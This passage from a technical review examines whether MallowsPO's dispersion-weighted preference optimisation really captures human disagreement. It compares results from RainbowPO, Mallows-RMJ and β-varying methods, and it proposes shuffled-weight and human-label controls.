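MallowsPO-θ beats DPO in five of the six settings, and its average gain over all six is 0.8 points. Its largest gain is in the setting where DPO scores lowest. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win at least five of the six settings about 22% of the time. The choice of settings affects the score much more than the choice of method does, since DPO's own score ranges from 27.42% to 42.55%.

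### Preferences of a single scorer

The Llama3 experiments used an automatic rater, ArmoRM, to choose the preference pairs, so the labels did not capture disagreement among people. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts for preference training.

ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score, so its preferences don't vary. If we treat it as the population of judges, every prompt has the same dispersion index. Scaling the weights to average 1 would then give every prompt a weight of 1, making MallowsPO-θ identical to DPO. A gain from unequal weights therefore can't come from matching how much the labellers disagree.

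The weights might still help for another reason. For example, ArmoRM could make more mistakes on prompts that allow many kinds of answer, and a low weight would limit the early effect of those mistakes. But the weight would then indicate errors in a reward model. To connect this with human disagreement, a researcher would have to show that ArmoRM is least reliable on the prompts that divide people.

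The evaluation has the same limit. AlpacaEval 2 uses one model as a judge, so a higher score means that this judge preferred more of the answers. It doesn't show that the trained model handles contested questions in a way that suits more people.

### Contextual scaling in RainbowPO

Zhao and colleagues tested the dispersion weight, which they call "contextual scaling", as one of several possible improvements to DPO. Their team overlaps with the one behind MallowsPO, so this is not a fully independent test. It also used the same model, prompts and scorer for the labels as MallowsPO.

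They added the weight to three versions of DPO. The first was plain DPO. The second had length normalisation, which divides each completion's log-ratio by its length, as SimPO does with log-probabilities. The third also had a modified reference model and a different warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. They used two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-70B. The table shows the change in percentage points when they added the dispersion weight:

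| Starting point | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo, ordinary | Llama3-70B, length-controlled | Llama3-70B, ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.74 | −0.85 | +2.28 | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| DPO with length normalisation | +1.65 | −0.01 | +0.51 | −0.74 | +0.35 |
| DPO with all three changes | +3.14 | +2.04 | +0.57 | −0.26 | +1.37 |

By itself, the weight made almost no difference on average. It slightly lowered DPO's length-controlled score from GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Chen and colleagues had found a gain of 0.55. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

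The last row shows the strongest result for the dispersion weight in any of these experiments. The weight raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.52% to 51.66%, a gain of nearly three standard errors given the reported deviations of about 0.8 on each figure. But the improvement was much smaller when Llama3-70B judged the same answers. The win-rate gain is also the largest of the twelve single-score changes in the table, and the authors tuned at least some settings on the benchmark itself, so it probably overstates the effect.

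The paper also reports an ablation, which removes one component at a time from the full method. Removing contextual scaling lowers the score from 51.66% to 48.52%. Every figure in that row matches the figures from just before the authors added the weight, so this is the same comparison in reverse and adds no evidence. Removing length normalisation instead has a larger effect, lowering the score to 45.68%.

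The printed formula in *RainbowPO* has no scaling constant, so adding the weight may also have changed the average strength of β, and part of the gain could come from that. Giving every prompt the same weight, equal to the average of the estimated weights, would test this.

Ordinary tuning can produce gains about as large as most of those from the dispersion weight. In the same study, further adjusting DPO's settings raised its score from 41.88% to 43.65%. SimPO's score differed by a similar amount between papers, at 48.40% in that study and 50.04% in the MallowsPO paper, although both teams started from the same model.

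### Mallows-RMJ

*Beyond Pairwise*, by a separate team, presents methods that use the dispersion index to weight the whole loss. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers per prompt, and the reward model Skywork ranked them, so these labels also come from a single automatic scorer.

They trained on three kinds of feedback: the best and worst answers as a pair, the best answer out of five, and the top two out of five in order. For the last two, they compared Mallows-RMJ with a multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several answers and has no dispersion index. They judged the results with GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems:

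| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, ordinary | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pair | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pair | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% |
| Multinomial logit, best of five | 41.33% | 48.08% | 35.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 39.19% | 51.17% | 36.3% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% |

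With pairs, Mallows-RMJ beat DPO by 8.5 points on the ordinary win rate but lost by 1.9 points once the benchmark adjusted for length, which suggests that much of its advantage came from longer answers. With the top two answers, Mallows-RMJ also led DPO slightly on the length-controlled score, but it had more information about each prompt.

Richer feedback explains much of the improvement. The multinomial logit model, which uses no dispersion index, was trained on the best of five and gained 7.8 points over DPO on the ordinary win rate. Mallows-RMJ gained 10.9 points from the same feedback. The remaining 3.1 points could come from the different shape of its loss or from the dispersion weights. On the length-controlled score, the multinomial logit model was ahead by about 2 points.

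The authors repeated the Arena-Hard test with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Mallows-RMJ trained on the top two answers scored 25.8% and DPO scored 25.9%, so Mallows-RMJ lost its earlier lead of 4.6 points. The pairwise version's lead fell from 3.9 points to 1.5.

Results on two other models were also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ with the top two answers scored 3.7 points higher than DPO on the ordinary win rate but 2.4 points lower on the length-controlled win rate. On Mistral-7B, it scored 6.3 points higher on the length-controlled win rate, and the two methods were level on Arena-Hard.

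For φ(x), the authors used the entropy estimate from MallowsPO and averaged it over all the answers in a set instead of just two. They didn't test a version with the same φ for every prompt, which would have shown how much the weights contributed. They also didn't include MallowsPO as a baseline, so the paper doesn't show which use of the index works better.

All the language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than nine billion parameters. The results may not carry over to current models, which have been trained differently and can have quite different entropies on the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues leave tests on other models to future work.

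### Varying β for other reasons

In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues say they have not yet explored "why MallowsPO outperforms DPO". The gains might have nothing to do with human disagreement. MallowsPO-θ is DPO with a different β for each prompt, and other methods also vary β, for reasons unrelated to how much people disagree.

β-DPO (2024) sets β for each batch of training pairs. It looks at the gap between the rewards that the model implies for the preferred and rejected completions, and raises β when the average gap in the batch is large. It also filters out pairs with unusual gaps. The aim is to respond to the quality of the data.

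ε-DPO (2025) adjusts β for each pair. It uses the probabilities from the trained model and the reference model to estimate how strongly the model would favour the preferred completion if β were slightly higher or lower. If a change in one direction would strengthen that preference, it moves β in that direction. This criterion concerns the model's fit to the label it has, and the method makes no estimate of how many other people would choose the same completion.

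Another case is ORPO, a method that trains without a reference model and compares the odds of the two completions. Zhao and colleagues show that its preference loss is close to a length-normalised version of DPO with no reference model and with

$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1-p(y_l \mid x)},$$

where $p(y_l \mid x)$ is the model's typical probability per token for the rejected completion. If $p$ is 0.5, the multiplier is 2. If $p$ is 0.8, it is 5. A rejected completion that the model finds easy to predict therefore receives a larger multiplier.

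The entropy estimate and ORPO's multiplier weight prompts similarly, because both give a high weight to text that is easy to predict. But ORPO's multiplier follows from the arithmetic of odds rather than a theory of dispersion, and only the entropy weight is described as human agreement.

ORPO's benchmark results don't show whether its multiplier helps. ORPO scored 22.91% on AlpacaEval 2 after one pass through the data, against 37.95% for DPO, but it also differs from DPO in having no reference model and in adding a loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred completion. Comparing published gains for β-DPO, ε-DPO and MallowsPO would mix the effect of each method with differences in data, judges and tuning. A fair comparison would train all three from the same model on the same pairs and put equal effort into choosing β for each. If β-DPO or ε-DPO then did as well as MallowsPO, varying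 β would be enough to explain the gain. If MallowsPO did better, that would be evidence that the entropy estimate helps, but not that it measures human disagreement.

### Shuffling the weights

The most direct control would take the neg-log dispersion estimates that MallowsPO uses as weights, shuffle them at random between prompts and train with the same loss. The average and spread of the weights would stay the same, and only the connection between a prompt and its own estimate would be lost.

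| Training run | Weight for "1 + 1 = ?" | Weight for the best US city |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| MallowsPO-θ | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| MallowsPO-θ with shuffled weights | either value, at random | either value, at random |

If the shuffled run did as well as ordinary MallowsPO-θ, the gain would have to come from using unequal weights, not from the dispersion estimates. If it did only as well as DPO, the gain would depend on matching the weights to the right prompts. Neither the MallowsPO paper nor *Beyond Pairwise* reports this control.

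The researcher should repeat the shuffle several times, since one random assignment could be lucky. AlpacaEval 2 also has too few questions to detect an effect as small as DPO's 0.55 points. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a gain of that size would need about 16 times as many questions to reach two standard errors. Comparing the models question by question would reduce that number. It would be easier to start with the larger gains of 1.85 points with SimPO and 3.14 points in RainbowPO.

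A successful control would still not show what the weights measure. They could help because they reflect answer length, the number of earlier turns in a conversation or gaps in the model's knowledge. Shuffling weights only among prompts with similar answer lengths would control for length, and the same method could control for the number of turns.

To test whether human disagreement itself helps, the researcher could train another model with weights based on repeated human judgements. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judges each, which is enough for a small training run. Weights from four votes would be noisy, so a fairer test might use the votes to train a predictor of disagreement and base the weights on its predictions. If those weights improved the model more than entropy weights with the same spread, that would be good evidence that the benefit comes from disagreement among people.
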